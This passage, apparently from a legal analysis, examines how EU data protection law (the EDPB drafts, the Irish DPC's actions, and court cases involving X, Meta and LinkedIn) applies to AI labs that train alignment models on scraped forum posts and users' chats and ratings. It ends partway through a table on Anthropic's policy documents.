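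The two examples are consistent with the idea that a narrow collection leads to identifiable people and heavier duties, but they differ in too many ways to prove it. Example 3 has fewer people, newer posts, full names and working email addresses. Those names and addresses would identify the 5,000 people just as well if they had been collected in a crawl of the whole web. A targeted collection of old, unsigned posts would be more like Example 2.

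Targeting itself makes it easier to identify who wrote a post, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a post reveals a combination of traits, such as age, occupation and number of children, that one person in 2,000 shares. If any of 10 million people could have written the post, about 5,000 of them fit the description. If a reader knows that the post came from a group of 5,000 people, only two or three do. The calculation assumes that the traits are as common inside the group as outside it, which will not be true of any trait that brought the members together.

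Oh and colleagues add that a person's communities, commenting patterns and connections can identify them even after a researcher removes the names. They consider true anonymisation of social media data unachievable. Membership of a community can also be revealing in itself, since a post from a forum for people with bipolar disorder may indicate that the poster has the condition.

Targeted collection narrows down who each person might be, but broad scraping gathers more about them. A broad scrape can collect one person's posts from a health forum, a football site and a local newspaper's comment section, all under the same username, so anyone with the dataset can link them. The EDPB lists the volume of data per person and the combination of datasets among the factors that make processing more serious.

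The inference is therefore about half right. Targeted scraping is easier to justify as minimal, and it does make a person easier to find for someone who knows the text's source. But it does not add identifying information to the text, and a lab can remove such information far more effectively because 80,000 exchanges are few enough to filter carefully and check by hand. A lab can reduce the remaining risk by storing the source forum's name separately from the training text and restricting access to the name.

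It is less clear whether a lab can avoid Example 3 by never recording usernames. The GDPR does not oblige a controller to collect or keep identifying data solely to comply with the rules, and data minimisation calls for collecting less. But if a lab could have messaged every member while scraping and chose a method that made this impossible, it may struggle to convince an authority that informing them was too much effort. The draft does not address this situation.

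Example 3 is also only about informing people. The EDPB does not say in it that the provider passes the three-step test. The provider could write to all 5,000 members and still find that their rights override its interest.

### Step three: what people can reasonably expect

The balancing test compares the lab's interest with the effects on the people whose data it uses. These effects include losing control over their own words and the risk that a model will reproduce them. The EDPB also worries about a chilling effect, in which people stop speaking freely because they feel watched. A model with web search might help somebody work out who wrote an anonymous post, which would matter a great deal to a person who had described an addiction.

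On the other side of the balancing test, the lab may count benefits to the public and to the people in the dataset. The posters might one day ask the assistant about a symptom themselves. Their benefit is real but small, since most of the gain goes to other people and the posters bear the risk.

Much depends on whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data. Telling them helps, but the EDPB does not consider a line in a privacy policy enough. It also considers whether the data were public, where they came from, what privacy settings the site offered, and whether people know that the data are online at all. The GDPR's preamble refers to expectations at the time and in the context of the collection, and a lab collects scraped text when it scrapes it. Somebody who posted in 2014 may be well aware of AI training by then if they are still active on the forum, but can hardly expect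 anything to happen to the post if they forgot about it ten years ago.

The draft gives examples of the two extremes. In Example 4, a person uploads material to a freely accessible platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen, so that person can reasonably expect third parties to use the material to develop AI. In Example 5, the platform prohibits scraping through robots.txt and CAPTCHA and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data, so its users cannot reasonably expect such use.

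### The legal weight of robots.txt, CAPTCHA and logins

A robots.txt file lists the parts of a website that automated crawlers may and may not visit, but nothing technical stops a crawler from ignoring it. A CAPTCHA is a small task meant to be easy for humans and hard for machines, and a login keeps out anyone without an account.

The EDPB has become stricter about these signals. In 2024 it listed respect for robots.txt as one of several measures that might help a scraper pass the balancing test. Its 2026 draft also places it under data minimisation, among the things a controller should do before collecting data. If the final text keeps this, authorities will expect everyone to respect robots.txt, and a lab that ignores it will have trouble before it reaches the balancing test.

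The signals count again in the balancing test because they can affect what people expect. Under the draft, people are less likely to expect scraping if they know that the site tries to prevent it. Few forum members have ever opened a robots.txt file, but a CAPTCHA, a login or a plain statement in the forum's rules is more visible. Example 5 combines robots.txt, CAPTCHA and an express statement, so a lab cannot tell from it how much weight a robots.txt file would carry alone.

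The file expresses the wishes of the site's operator, which may not be those of its members. An operator might block crawlers because it hopes to sell the posts to an AI company, or allow them because it wants search engines to find the site. The absence of a prohibition is therefore weak evidence of what members want, and the EDPB states in the draft that it does not amount to consent.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, takes a similar position. It accepts that scraping generally rests on legitimate interest, but *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (CNIL, 2026) requires additional measures to protect people. According to Hogan Lovells' *Processing personal data while developing an AI system*, the CNIL considers a site's terms of use, robots.txt and CAPTCHA when it assesses people's expectations.

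Oh and colleagues explain that EU copyright law lets rightholders use machine-readable means, which can include robots.txt, to reserve their works against commercial text and data mining. Research organisations have a separate right, which a website's terms cannot override, to mine lawfully accessible content for scientific research. A private lab doesn't have that right and remains bound by the terms. A research organisation that may mine a forum under copyright law must still comply with the GDPR.

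In the draft, the EDPB suggests leaving out, as a safeguard, personal data that people can see only after logging in. It makes the same suggestion for data that are technically open but that people would not realise are open, for instance when a social network sends a scraper more information than it shows to an ordinary visitor.

### Which safeguards count

If people's rights would otherwise override the lab's interest, the lab can add safeguards until those rights no longer override it. The EDPB warns in its draft that these safeguards must not be confused with measures the GDPR requires anyway, so a lab cannot count required measures as added safeguards. Applying this distinction to some common measures gives roughly the following result.

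| Measure | Does the GDPR already require it, on the EDPB's reading? |
|---|---|
| Leaving out sites that clearly oppose scraping | Yes, as data minimisation |
| Filtering out phone numbers and similar items | Yes, as data minimisation |
| Publishing a notice about the scraping | Yes, where the lab does not inform people individually |
| Considering objections that people justify by their own situation | Yes, under Article 21 |
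| Replacing real names with invented ones | Often, because the model rarely needs the real ones |
| Offering an opt-out without conditions before training starts | No |
| Waiting between collection and training, so that people have time to react | No |
| Deleting data on request even where the right to erasure does not apply | No |
| Publishing the balancing test itself | No |

Measures that take effect before training deserve the most weight, because the EDPB accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a finished model. An opt-out offered after training may not help the person who uses it until the lab trains its next model.

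The final guidelines of November 2026 complicate the table. Wery reports that they now require controllers and authorities to take account of safeguards the GDPR already imposes, as well as the positive effects of the processing. The scraping draft cites the 2024 version of the guidelines on this point, so the EDPB will presumably have to revise the draft. The change to the guidelines makes sense because removing phone numbers protects people equally whether or not a law requires it, and that protection should be counted in a test of the impact on people.

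One way to reconcile the two texts is to count the compulsory safeguards when estimating how seriously the scraping affects people, and then ask whether the lab needs to add voluntary ones. In its comments on the first version, CIPL (2024), an industry-backed think tank, had similarly asked the EDPB to treat mitigating measures as part of one overall assessment, so that a company would not have to repeat the whole test after adding one. Until the EDPB finalises the scraping guidelines, a cautious lab will include at least a few measures from the bottom half of the table.

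Example 7 describes a collection that would generally pass the test. A developer of a text model uses only freely accessible sources where people have manifestly made the content public themselves. It excludes copyrighted material unless the rightholders have left it open to text and data mining. It also limits memorisation and harmful outputs, helps people exercise their rights where it can identify them, and names its sources in a public privacy policy. By contrast, the company in Example 6 collects public voice recordings for a voice generator without taking extra measures, and cannot rely on legitimate interest.

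Forum text fits Example 7 imperfectly because people post about others as well as themselves. A woman who describes her own migraine has made that information public, but her husband has not made his depression public if she is the one who describes it.

### The 80,000 exchanges on two different forums

Suppose the lab can get its 80,000 exchanges from either of two forums. Anyone can read the open forum, its robots.txt file allows crawlers, and its rules warn members that others may copy their posts, including for AI. Only registered members can read threads on the login forum, its robots.txt file disallows crawlers, and its terms forbid AI training.

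| | Open forum | Login forum |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest | Correcting a measured fault in the assistant's health advice | The same |
| Necessity | Plausible, if synthetic exchanges give worse results and the lab collects only relevant threads | Doubtful, because the open forum could supply similar threads |
| Expectations | Close to Example 4 | Close to Example 5 |
| Informing people | A public notice may be enough for old posts under pseudonyms | Individual messages, if members are identifiable and the lab can reach them |
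| Likely result | Passes with extra safeguards | Fails |

For the open forum, the first step is straightforward. For the second, the lab presents its experiment with synthetic data and its collection criteria. The third is harder to decide. The posters chose a public place and had fair warning, but they wrote about their bodies, often at a bad moment, and sometimes about their relatives. The lab should drop usernames, replace names in the text, remove exchanges that are mainly about someone other than the poster, publish its plan, and give people two months to opt out before training begins. With those measures, the balance probably favours the lab. The relatives are the weak point because they had no say, and an authority that looked at a sample full of other people's diagnoses could reasonably decide against the lab.

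Even if the balance favours the lab, it still needs an Article 9 exception for the health data in the posts.

If the open forum is small and active, with real names and a working message function, the lab would be wise to follow Example 3 and write to the members. Many health forums are mid-sized and have pseudonyms and private messages, a case that neither of the EDPB's examples covers.

Members of the login forum posted on the understanding that outsiders could not read their posts, and the forum told them that AI developers could not use them. Safeguards can hardly fix this, because the one the EDPB recommends for such material is to leave it out. The safety benefit does not justify the scraping either. The assistant may need better training data, but the lab can get similar threads from an open forum. The lab's argument would be stronger if the login forum were the only place where, say,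 patients with a rare disease compared symptoms. Even then, asking the patients for permission would be less intrusive than scraping their posts.

A licence from the forum's owner would solve the problem with the terms and perhaps the copyright problem, but it would not change what members expected when they wrote their posts. To address those expectations, the lab and the forum would have to ask the members, and the lab could then rely on consent from those who agree.

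A lab that trains on the login forum anyway risks a fine, and the EDPB notes that an authority can also order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority can order the lab to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate.

### The objection that scrapers cannot know what they collect

Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, criticises the EDPB for expecting scrapers to know things they cannot know. In its draft, the EDPB concedes that an organisation crawling without criteria may have little idea what personal data it collects, but still expects it to map the data, exclude sources and filter out categories in advance. The blog argues that the EDPB has restated duties written for controllers who know their data without explaining what accountability means for those who don't.

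The best reply is that no company has to crawl without criteria. A company that cannot tell what it is collecting can collect less, or collect from places it has looked at first. Its duties should not be lighter because it chose a method that guarantees it won't know what it collects. It can also meet those duties without perfect knowledge. For example, it can exclude a site without reading every page, or run a filter that catches most phone numbers without knowing how many there are. Under the draft, a controller that picks up sensitive data by accident should take measures within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and delete the data once it identifies them.

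The objection has some force against broad pre-training crawls but very little against alignment datasets. The lab can draw a random sample of 2,000 exchanges from its 80,000 and have people read them. If a random sample of *n* items contains no example of a problem, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the readers find no full names in the 2,000 exchanges, the lab can state with 95% confidence, and an authority can check, that fewer than 0.15% of exchanges contain one, or fewer than about 120 in the whole dataset.

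Privacy World reads the draft as a standard of diligence, under which a scraper complies by documenting its criteria, exclusions and filters. It has no objection to that standard as long as the EDPB acknowledges it as such. If documentation is enough, developers will put their effort into documentation rather than less intrusive collection.

The blog is less persuasive on the duty to inform people. It argues that the draft essentially limits the disproportionate-effort exemption to archiving, research and statistics, purposes that commercial training does not serve. The EDPB says other controllers should not routinely rely on the exemption, but it grants the exemption to an AI developer in Example 2, and the guidelines cover only private organisations.

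Privacy World's criticism of output filters is better. These filters stop a model from displaying personal data it has memorised, but the data remain in the model. Privacy World argues that a balancing test that gives credit for filters measures the developer's effort more than the effect on people. That is true of people's control over their data, which a filter does not restore, but less true of the risk that a stranger will read about someone's illness, which a good filter does reduce. A lab with a dataset of 80,000 items can avoid most of the dispute by removing identifying details before training, while removal still works.

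The blog also objects to the copyright condition in Example 7. Data protection authorities have neither the evidence nor, in principle, the power to decide whether a scraper infringed a website's rights. Courts hearing scraping disputes have looked at whether the parties had made a contract and whether the law protected the database. The operator's opposition alone has rarely decided the case. An authority could avoid that problem by treating a prohibition only as evidence of what the forum's members expected, which it can assess without deciding whether the prohibition binds the scraper.

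## The legitimate-interest test for users' posts, conversations and ratings

A company that trains on its own users' data can notify them before it starts, explain its plan and give them a setting to opt out, which a scraper usually cannot do. This helps with the balancing test. But chats and messages are far more private than forum posts, and they contain information about people who have no account and will never see the notice.

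Since the EDPB's scraping draft does not cover data that an organisation already holds, a lab has to work from the EDPB's opinion on AI models and its general guidelines on legitimate interest. In the final version of those guidelines, the EDPB warns controllers not to treat legitimate interest as a last resort, but also not to choose it automatically because it seems less constraining than the alternatives. Labs have few precedents for applying these principles, and the most useful come from Ireland's DPC and the German courts, which have dealt with X, Meta, LinkedIn and the makers of AI agents since 2024.

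### X and Grok

Between 7 May and 1 August 2024, X processed its European users' public posts to train Grok, the AI model behind its platform's chatbot. Kelly and O'Shea explain that X had turned data sharing on by default and added an opt-out setting later. X claimed legitimate interest as its legal basis. The consumer groups Euroconsumers and Altroconsumo complained to the DPC that X's September 2023 privacy policy did not make clear how that basis applied to AI training. They also argued that X was collecting more data than it needed.

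The DPC took X to the Irish High Court in August 2024, using its power to seek urgent orders for the first time. According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), the DPC claimed that X had refused to stop using the posts or to postpone the next version of Grok. X agreed on 8 August to suspend the processing. The judge, Leonie Reynolds, remarked that day that X seemed to accept that extra safeguards were necessary. But X had introduced them months after it began using the posts, and not for all users at once. The Data Protection Commission (2024) published her remarks when the case ended.

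The case ended on 4 September, when X gave a permanent undertaking to delete the posts from those three months and not to process them. X's lawyer said the company had already deleted them. The court struck out the case without deciding whether the training was lawful. X denied any breach and had called the orders the DPC wanted "draconian". The reported terms of the undertaking do not mention any version of Grok already trained on the posts.

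The case is more informative about the timing of safeguards than about legitimate interest. Public posts are the least private data a social network holds, and X still had to give up three months of them, largely because its safeguards came late. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used its users' public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). Unlike the undertaking, an inquiry can lead to a binding decision and a fine.

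### Meta and the Cologne court

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it wanted to train its language models on European users' data, and told the users in June. noyb filed complaints in 11 EU countries, the DPC asked for a delay, and Meta paused. *AI hot mess* (2025), a critical analysis by the German law professor Pesch, describes these events. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May, using adults' public content on Facebook and Instagram, including posts and comments made since they opened their accounts, and their interactions with its AI assistant.

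A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an interim injunction against Meta and later published the judgment. It challenged only Meta's use of public content. The court therefore did not rule on Meta's use of chats with its assistant, which are much closer to the data a lab uses for alignment.

As safeguards, Meta notified users in its apps and by email about six weeks ahead, provided an objection form, and let people make their existing posts private. It also said it would de-identify the data. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, this covered full names, phone numbers, card numbers and postal addresses, among other items, but not faces in photographs. The court did not regard the result as anonymous, but had no doubt that the measures reduced the overall risk.

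On 23 May 2025 the court rejected the application after going through the three steps:

- **Interest:** Meta wanted to offer an assistant adapted to regional customs. The court found this precise enough, and not speculative, because Meta was about to start.
- **Necessity:** The consumer organisation suggested synthetic or anonymised data, or training only on users' interactions with the AI. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative and said that the law must not impose requirements nobody could meet.
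- **Balancing:** The posts were already public, and search engines could find them, so the court did not expect training to cause people new social or professional harm. It acknowledged that a model might reproduce personal data and that deleting data from it later would be difficult, but considered the opt-out effective.

The consumer organisation's suggestion about AI interactions is surprising, because Meta would have relied entirely on private conversations instead of public posts. This would have involved less data, but would hardly have been less intrusive.

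The court's reasoning about users' expectations is more useful to other companies. It held that users could reasonably expect AI training only on content they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's original announcement. It found no such expectation for older content but let Meta use that too. On this reasoning, a lack of expectation counts against a company but does not decide the case. The court also did not accept that the AI industry's habit of scraping affects what people should expect.

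The court acknowledged that the opt-out had limits. If someone posts a photograph of a friend, only the person who posted it can keep it out of training. Schools, kindergartens and businesses could not object at all for their accounts, so a kindergarten's public photographs of children stayed out of training only if the kindergarten made them private. The court still thought it more likely than not that the controls would work in practice. It was less sure of its view that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data protects third parties only once they ask for removal. According to heise online, the court said it would refer this question to the Court of Justice in a full trial.

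### How much the Cologne judgment is worth

The court reviewed the case only summarily. Meta had the burden of proving necessity, but in urgent proceedings it only had to show that its account was slightly more likely than not. At a full trial, the court would have to be convinced. Loschelder (2025) notes that the ruling is final, so nobody can appeal against the refusal of an injunction, but the ruling does not settle the underlying dispute.

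The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the decision convincing, while Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called it "unbelievable". Pesch mainly objects that the court relied too heavily on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the DPC issued the night before the hearing. The press release cited no provision of the GDPR. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the consumer organisation's side, told her that the judges had said they would probably have to follow the DPC's assessment.

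The Data Protection Commission (DPC) states in its *Annual Report 2025* that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of personal data for training. If the judges treated the DPC's position as an endorsement, they gave it more weight than the DPC did. The DPC had obtained some improvements, including a better objection form and longer notice, and required Meta to report on its safeguards after a training run.

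According to Pesch's sources, Hamburg's data protection authority announced at the hearing that it would act against Meta. It dropped the plan after the judgment. A Dutch foundation then asked a court in Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training. In August 2025, eleven weeks after Meta had started, the court dismissed the application as not urgent enough, without deciding whether the training was lawful.

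### LinkedIn

LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it intended to train its own generative models on European members' data from early November. The DPC raised concerns about transparency, the amount of data, sensitive information and members under 18. LinkedIn then reduced the types of data it would use and shortened the period they came from. It also improved its notices, added measures to exclude minors, and introduced filters for pages and groups, such as those about trade unions, where people might share sensitive information. Members could opt out in their account settings or through a form, according to The Legal Wire's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training*.

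Shortening the period fits the Cologne court's view that people could not have expected AI training when they wrote their older posts. When filtering an alignment dataset, it is safer to exclude a whole trade union group than to inspect its posts one by one, because membership of the group is revealing in itself.

The DPC required LinkedIn to submit a report within five months of starting the training. It said LinkedIn had addressed its concerns well enough to make further intervention unnecessary "at present", but, as with Meta, it did not approve the training or find it compliant.

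### Private messages and AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user. To find an email about a delayed parcel and draft a reply, for example, it needs access to the user's mailbox, which also contains other people's messages. The DPC examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent before its European launch in July 2025 and asked for a technical demonstration of its safeguards. It mainly obtained changes to what OpenAI told users, including a warning to monitor an agent with so much authority to act for them.

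In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) reported that several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messaging services. After discussions with the DPC, these companies committed not to train on private communications. The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that it does not comply with the GDPR.

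The reference to non-users is important because a user's consent does not cover the people who write to them. A woman who emails her brother about her divorce probably doesn't know that he has connected an agent to his mailbox, and she has not agreed to anything.

The DPC did not name the companies, publish their commitments or explain which part of the law the training would break. It made no exception for safety training or for mailbox owners who consent. It did not address whether a company could use only the emails that the owner wrote, which often quote or describe the other person's messages. It also expressed concern about sensitive data, such as health records in connected apps, and said its discussions with the companies were continuing.

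The scope of the DPC's position is uncertain. It gave email and direct messaging as examples of private communications, and a person's conversation with an assistant is private too. But in the same statement it reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training, which suggests it does not consider all training on users' data unlawful. The position most likely covers an agent's summary of an email, since it contains data taken from the mailbox. A lab that trains on agents' conversations therefore has to record which parts came from a connected account.

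A message that a user shares deliberately is harder to classify. Pesch found that Meta, on its objection page in September 2025, ruled out training on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shared them with Meta's AI. She also points to recipients who use an AI tool to transcribe voice messages without telling the sender. In such cases the recipient has chosen to involve the AI, but the sender has no say. An exception for shared messages would be hard to defend now, although the DPC did not mention one.

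### Judgments and negotiated commitments

Only the two German rulings are judgments, and neither followed a full trial. X negotiated its undertaking with the Data Protection Commission (DPC) but gave it to a court, which makes it more serious than an ordinary promise. Meta's and LinkedIn's changes and the December 2026 commitments all came from talks with the DPC. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC describes its supervision as voluntary engagement, distinct from formal inquiries.

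By negotiating with companies, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can change a product before anyone's data is used to train a model, whereas an investigation may finish years after training. Negotiation also lets it reach more products. By its own count, the DPC (2026) engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, far more than it could have investigated formally.

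The disadvantage is that other companies learn little about what the law requires. A lab can copy LinkedIn's filters, notices and opt-out, but it can't know whether the DPC would have accepted less. It also can't rely on equal treatment, because the DPC has reserved the right to act against companies whose changes it has already reviewed. The DPC's view that training on private communications breaks the GDPR matters because the DPC supervises many of the companies concerned, but a court could reject that view.

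### Five kinds of data, from public to private

| Data | Who normally sees it | What the decisions settle | What a lab has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | Anyone | An interim ruling allowed Meta to train on adults' posts with notice, an opt-out and de-identification | Whether a full trial would have the same result, especially for old posts |
| Chat with an assistant | The user and, to some extent, the provider | Nothing directly, because the Cologne case excluded chats | Probably permissible after clear notice and a real chance to refuse, if the lab removes other people's details |
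| Rating with its conversation | The same | Nothing directly | The click is low-risk, but the conversation needs the same care as any other chat |
| Flagged conversation | The user and possibly safety reviewers | Nothing directly | The interest is stronger, but so are the possible consequences for the user |
| Mailbox opened to an agent | The user and the people they correspond with | The DPC considers training on it non-compliant, and several companies have promised not to do it | Whether a court would agree, and whether any form of consent or filtering could change the result |

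No decision directly applies to the three kinds of data that matter most for alignment, which are in the middle of the table. In the Cologne judgment, the court counted it in Meta's favor that anyone could already see the posts. A user's conversation about a miscarriage can't be found with a search engine, so if a model reproduced part of it, the harm would be new. Labs will still be tempted to stretch the judgment to cover chats, because Meta announced training on posts and chats together and offered users the same objection form for both.

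A rating can include both the user's click and the conversation it refers to. A user who presses a thumbs-down button knows that the company will receive an opinion about the answer, and probably expects it to use that opinion for improvements. The user may not realise that the company also keeps the entire conversation. Users are therefore much more likely to expect the company to use the click than the text. A short notice beside the button would inform them better than a paragraph in the privacy policy.

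For flagged conversations, a lab has to separate safety review from training. Most people would expect a provider to look at a conversation where someone asks how to poison a relative. They are less likely to expect it to be used for training, and a person who wrote about their own suicidal thoughts might be horrified. The lab can point to a strong interest in preventing harm, which possible victims share. It can also lower the risk by training only a safety classifier on these conversations. A classifier normally outputs a label or a score, so it is much less likely than a chatbot to repeat someone's words to a stranger.

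A mailbox belongs at the private end mainly because it involves so many people. A single flagged conversation can be more sensitive than any email, but a mailbox may contain years of messages from hundreds of people, none of whom wrote to the AI provider.

### Whether first-party data are the easier case

CIPL's *Legitimate Interests for Data in AI Training* (2025) makes the industry's case, drawing on discussions among data protection officers from leading companies. CIPL argues that an existing relationship with users does not limit a company's ability to rely on legitimate interest when it reuses their data for AI. Legitimate interest allows reuse for compatible purposes, whereas a company relying on consent would have to ask again for each new use. CIPL adds that in some languages, a company's own data may be the only source good enough to train a generative model.

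CIPL also doubts that consent protects people as well as it seems to. AI training is hard to understand, and people tire of consent requests. A company that has obtained consent may stop assessing the risks, while one that relies on legitimate interest has to keep justifying what it does. Refusals would leave gaps in the data, which could make models less accurate or less fair.

The Cologne court supported part of this argument. It considered scraping more intrusive than Meta's plan because Meta's safeguards would not apply to scraped data. Even Pesch accepts that Meta gave its users more control than its rivals did. She notes that X's users mostly learned about Grok's training from a viral post.

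Privacy advocates reply that these controls are weaker than they look. noyb objected in 2024 that Meta's policy offered no effective right to be forgotten, and Pesch confirms that users could object only to future training. She writes that the option to object was so well hidden that media outlets published instructions for finding it. In Cologne, the consumer organisation argued that Meta had not shown it needed the data and that its safeguards would not work well enough in practice. The court rejected both arguments, but it applied the lower standard of proof for interim proceedings.

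Advocates also emphasise how little anyone knows about what models memorise. Pesch proposes that companies first train and test models solely for research, and that courts and regulators demand the results. A lab could do this quite cheaply with an alignment dataset by fine-tuning a copy of its model, trying to make it repeat details from the conversations, and releasing nothing until it knew the result. The Cologne court had no comparable evidence about Meta's model, so it had to estimate the risk from general knowledge and Meta's description of its safeguards.

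Industry has the better argument about public posts, since a user who gets a clear notice and a working opt-out form is better off than someone whose posts a stranger scrapes. The argument is weaker for chats, because a company that can show every user an opt-out notice can just as easily ask for consent. CIPL calls consent unmanageable for large training datasets, which is convincing for scraped text but much less so for a chatbot's own users. The remaining objection is that users may refuse. This is a serious concern for data quality, but it does not make asking impractical.

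The industry's argument is weakest for third parties whom users mention. CIPL defines first-party data as data that a company collects from its users, customers or employees within an existing relationship. If a user discusses her mother's diabetes with a chatbot every week, the mother still has no such relationship with the chatbot's provider. She is worse off than a person mentioned in a friend's public Facebook post, who might see the post and ask the friend to remove it.

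### The 60,000 chats and 40,000 rated replies

The hypothetical lab chose consent as its legal basis for using its users' chats and ratings because it is looking for health content. Suppose its managers worry that too few users will agree and propose relying on legitimate interest instead. The lab would still need an Article 9 exception for the health data, but most of the difficulties appear in the three-step test alone.

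As with the forum posts, the lab's interest is in correcting a measured fault in the assistant's advice. Necessity is harder to show, because if 60,000 chats from willing users would be enough, the lab does not need chats from people who have not agreed. It would first have to ask users for consent and show that the resulting data were too few or too one-sided to correct the fault.

For the ratings, the lab must also justify how much of the conversation it keeps with each one. It could train one reward model on full conversations and another on only the rated answer and the two messages before it, then compare how well each predicts ratings left out of training. If the second model does as well, the lab should delete the rest of each conversation. Removing only the user's messages would not be enough, because an assistant's answer often repeats personal details, for example by suggesting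 that the user's mother may be dizzy because of her new tablets.

The proposal is weakest on the balancing test. The chats were never public, so the lab can't use the argument that helped Meta most. It could give six weeks' notice, offer a simple opt-out and use only chats that users wrote after the announcement. Although the Cologne court let Meta use older posts, relying on that ruling for old conversations about illness would be reckless. These measures would probably be enough for ordinary chats about cooking or travel, but the result is doubtful for chats that the lab selects because they discuss symptoms. For those, an authority would certainly ask why the lab had not requested consent.

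The lab should therefore keep its original choice. It can treat other people's information according to how it reached the chat:

- **Text that an agent retrieved from a mailbox or messaging app:** leave it out, along with any summary of it. The DPC's position applies most clearly here.
- **Messages and letters that a user pasted in:** leave these out too, like the letter from the mother's clinic.
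- **A user's own description of someone else:** keep the medical question, but remove or change the details that could identify the person.

Pasted messages are the hardest to find because they look like any other text in a chat. The lab can filter for greetings, signatures and email headers, then check how many messages the filter missed. Suppose that 5% of the 100,000 items contain a pasted message and the filter catches 90% of them. It would remove 4,500 items and miss 500. If the lab then read a random sample of 2,000 from the remaining 95,500, it would expect to find about ten with a pasted message. That is enough to estimate roughly how many the filter missed and decide whether to improve it or remove more by hand.

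Users who decline the consent request can still press the rating buttons. The lab can count their clicks to see how often people dislike the assistant's health answers, as long as it does not keep the conversations for training. These totals cannot train a reward model, but they can show whether the next version is better.

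## Carrying out opt-outs and objections in a training pipeline

A person who doesn't want a conversation used for training can turn off a setting, object under the GDPR, or ask the company to erase the data. Companies often handle these requests through the same help page, but each has its own conditions and effects.

| | Opt-out | Objection (Article 21) | Erasure request (Article 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
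| Source | The company offers it, often to help pass the balancing test | The GDPR, where the legal basis is legitimate interest or public task | The GDPR, whatever the legal basis |
| What the person must give | Nothing | Reasons that relate to their own situation | A ground, such as withdrawn consent, a successful objection or unlawful processing |
| When the company may refuse | When its own terms say so | When it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims | When no ground applies, or an exception does, such as legal claims |
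| Result | The company leaves the data out of training, as far as it has promised to | The company stops the use the person objected to | The company deletes the data |

Opting out of training does not delete any data. A user's earlier chats stay in her history because the company needs them to provide the service. If she deletes a chat from her history, a copy may remain in a training set. Where the legal basis is consent, she can withdraw it, and the company has no grounds to refuse.

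Meta calls its forms for European users objection forms, but they require no justification, according to RPTU's *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, so they work as opt-outs. Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025) reports noyb's complaint that Meta accepts objections only before it has used the data for training. Article 21 lets people object at any time, so a company that sets such a deadline must still consider later objections.

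### What the companies' terms allow

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policies, notices and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weak. Its written policies didn't mention training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface, and their table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified". Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. The companies typically excluded business customers' data unless the customer opted in.

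The researchers needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices alone. Few users will read that many, which weakens any argument that users expect their data to be used for training because a company disclosed it somewhere.

OpenAI relies on legitimate interest for training. According to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026, updated 4 June), it trains on users' content if the training setting is on or if the user provides feedback, but it does not train on Temporary Chats. OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the content and separated it from the account for model improvement. Deleting a chat may therefore leave an earlier de-identified copy in place.

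Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on ordinary consumer chats only if users opted in. It then showed existing users a pop-up with a training toggle that was already on, so they had to switch it off to refuse, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Anthropic moved the date of the change from 28 September to 8 October (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*). In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company promised to train only on new or resumed chats and not to use deleted conversations in future training. It keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

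Under the GDPR, leaving a training toggle on is not consent, although Anthropic describes it as users choosing to allow training. For those users, the company has to rely on legitimate interest instead. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic named an interest in ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society". That is much vaguer than the interests the EDPB asks controllers to state.

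Anthropic's table of legal bases has also become harder to use. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the January and July 2026 versions. In the part that refers readers to the training notice, the January version listed legitimate interest and consent "when users submit Feedback". The July version no longer ties consent to feedback, and it adds scientific research, which is not one of the six bases in Article 6. A user who regrets rating a conversation can't tell from the table whether she can withdraw consent, which Anthropic would have to accept, or has to object, which Anthropic could refuse.

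Google told users in May 2025 that it could train on their chats with Gemini, its assistant. The text of King and colleagues' study describes no clear way for users to refuse, but its table records an opt-out. Google kept chats for 18 months by default. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for three years, disconnected from the user's account. The study's comparison follows Californian law and does not list European legal bases. If Google trains on European users' chats by default, it cannot be relying on consent, which in practice leaves legitimate interest as the legal basis.

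Meta relies on legitimate interest, as Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) explains. King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out of training on chats in the policies they read, but Meta offers objection forms in Europe. According to RPTU, users must log in and submit separate forms for Facebook and Instagram, so a person who appears in a friend's posts but has no account can't use them.

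### Ratings and flagged conversations after an opt-out

The training setting mainly controls ordinary chats. Preference data comes from ratings, and much safety data comes from flagged conversations, so the exceptions to the setting for these two sources matter more for alignment than the setting does. Anthropic describes these exceptions differently in different documents.

| | Privacy policy (July 2026) | Training notice | Help page on personal data in training |
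|---|---|---|---|
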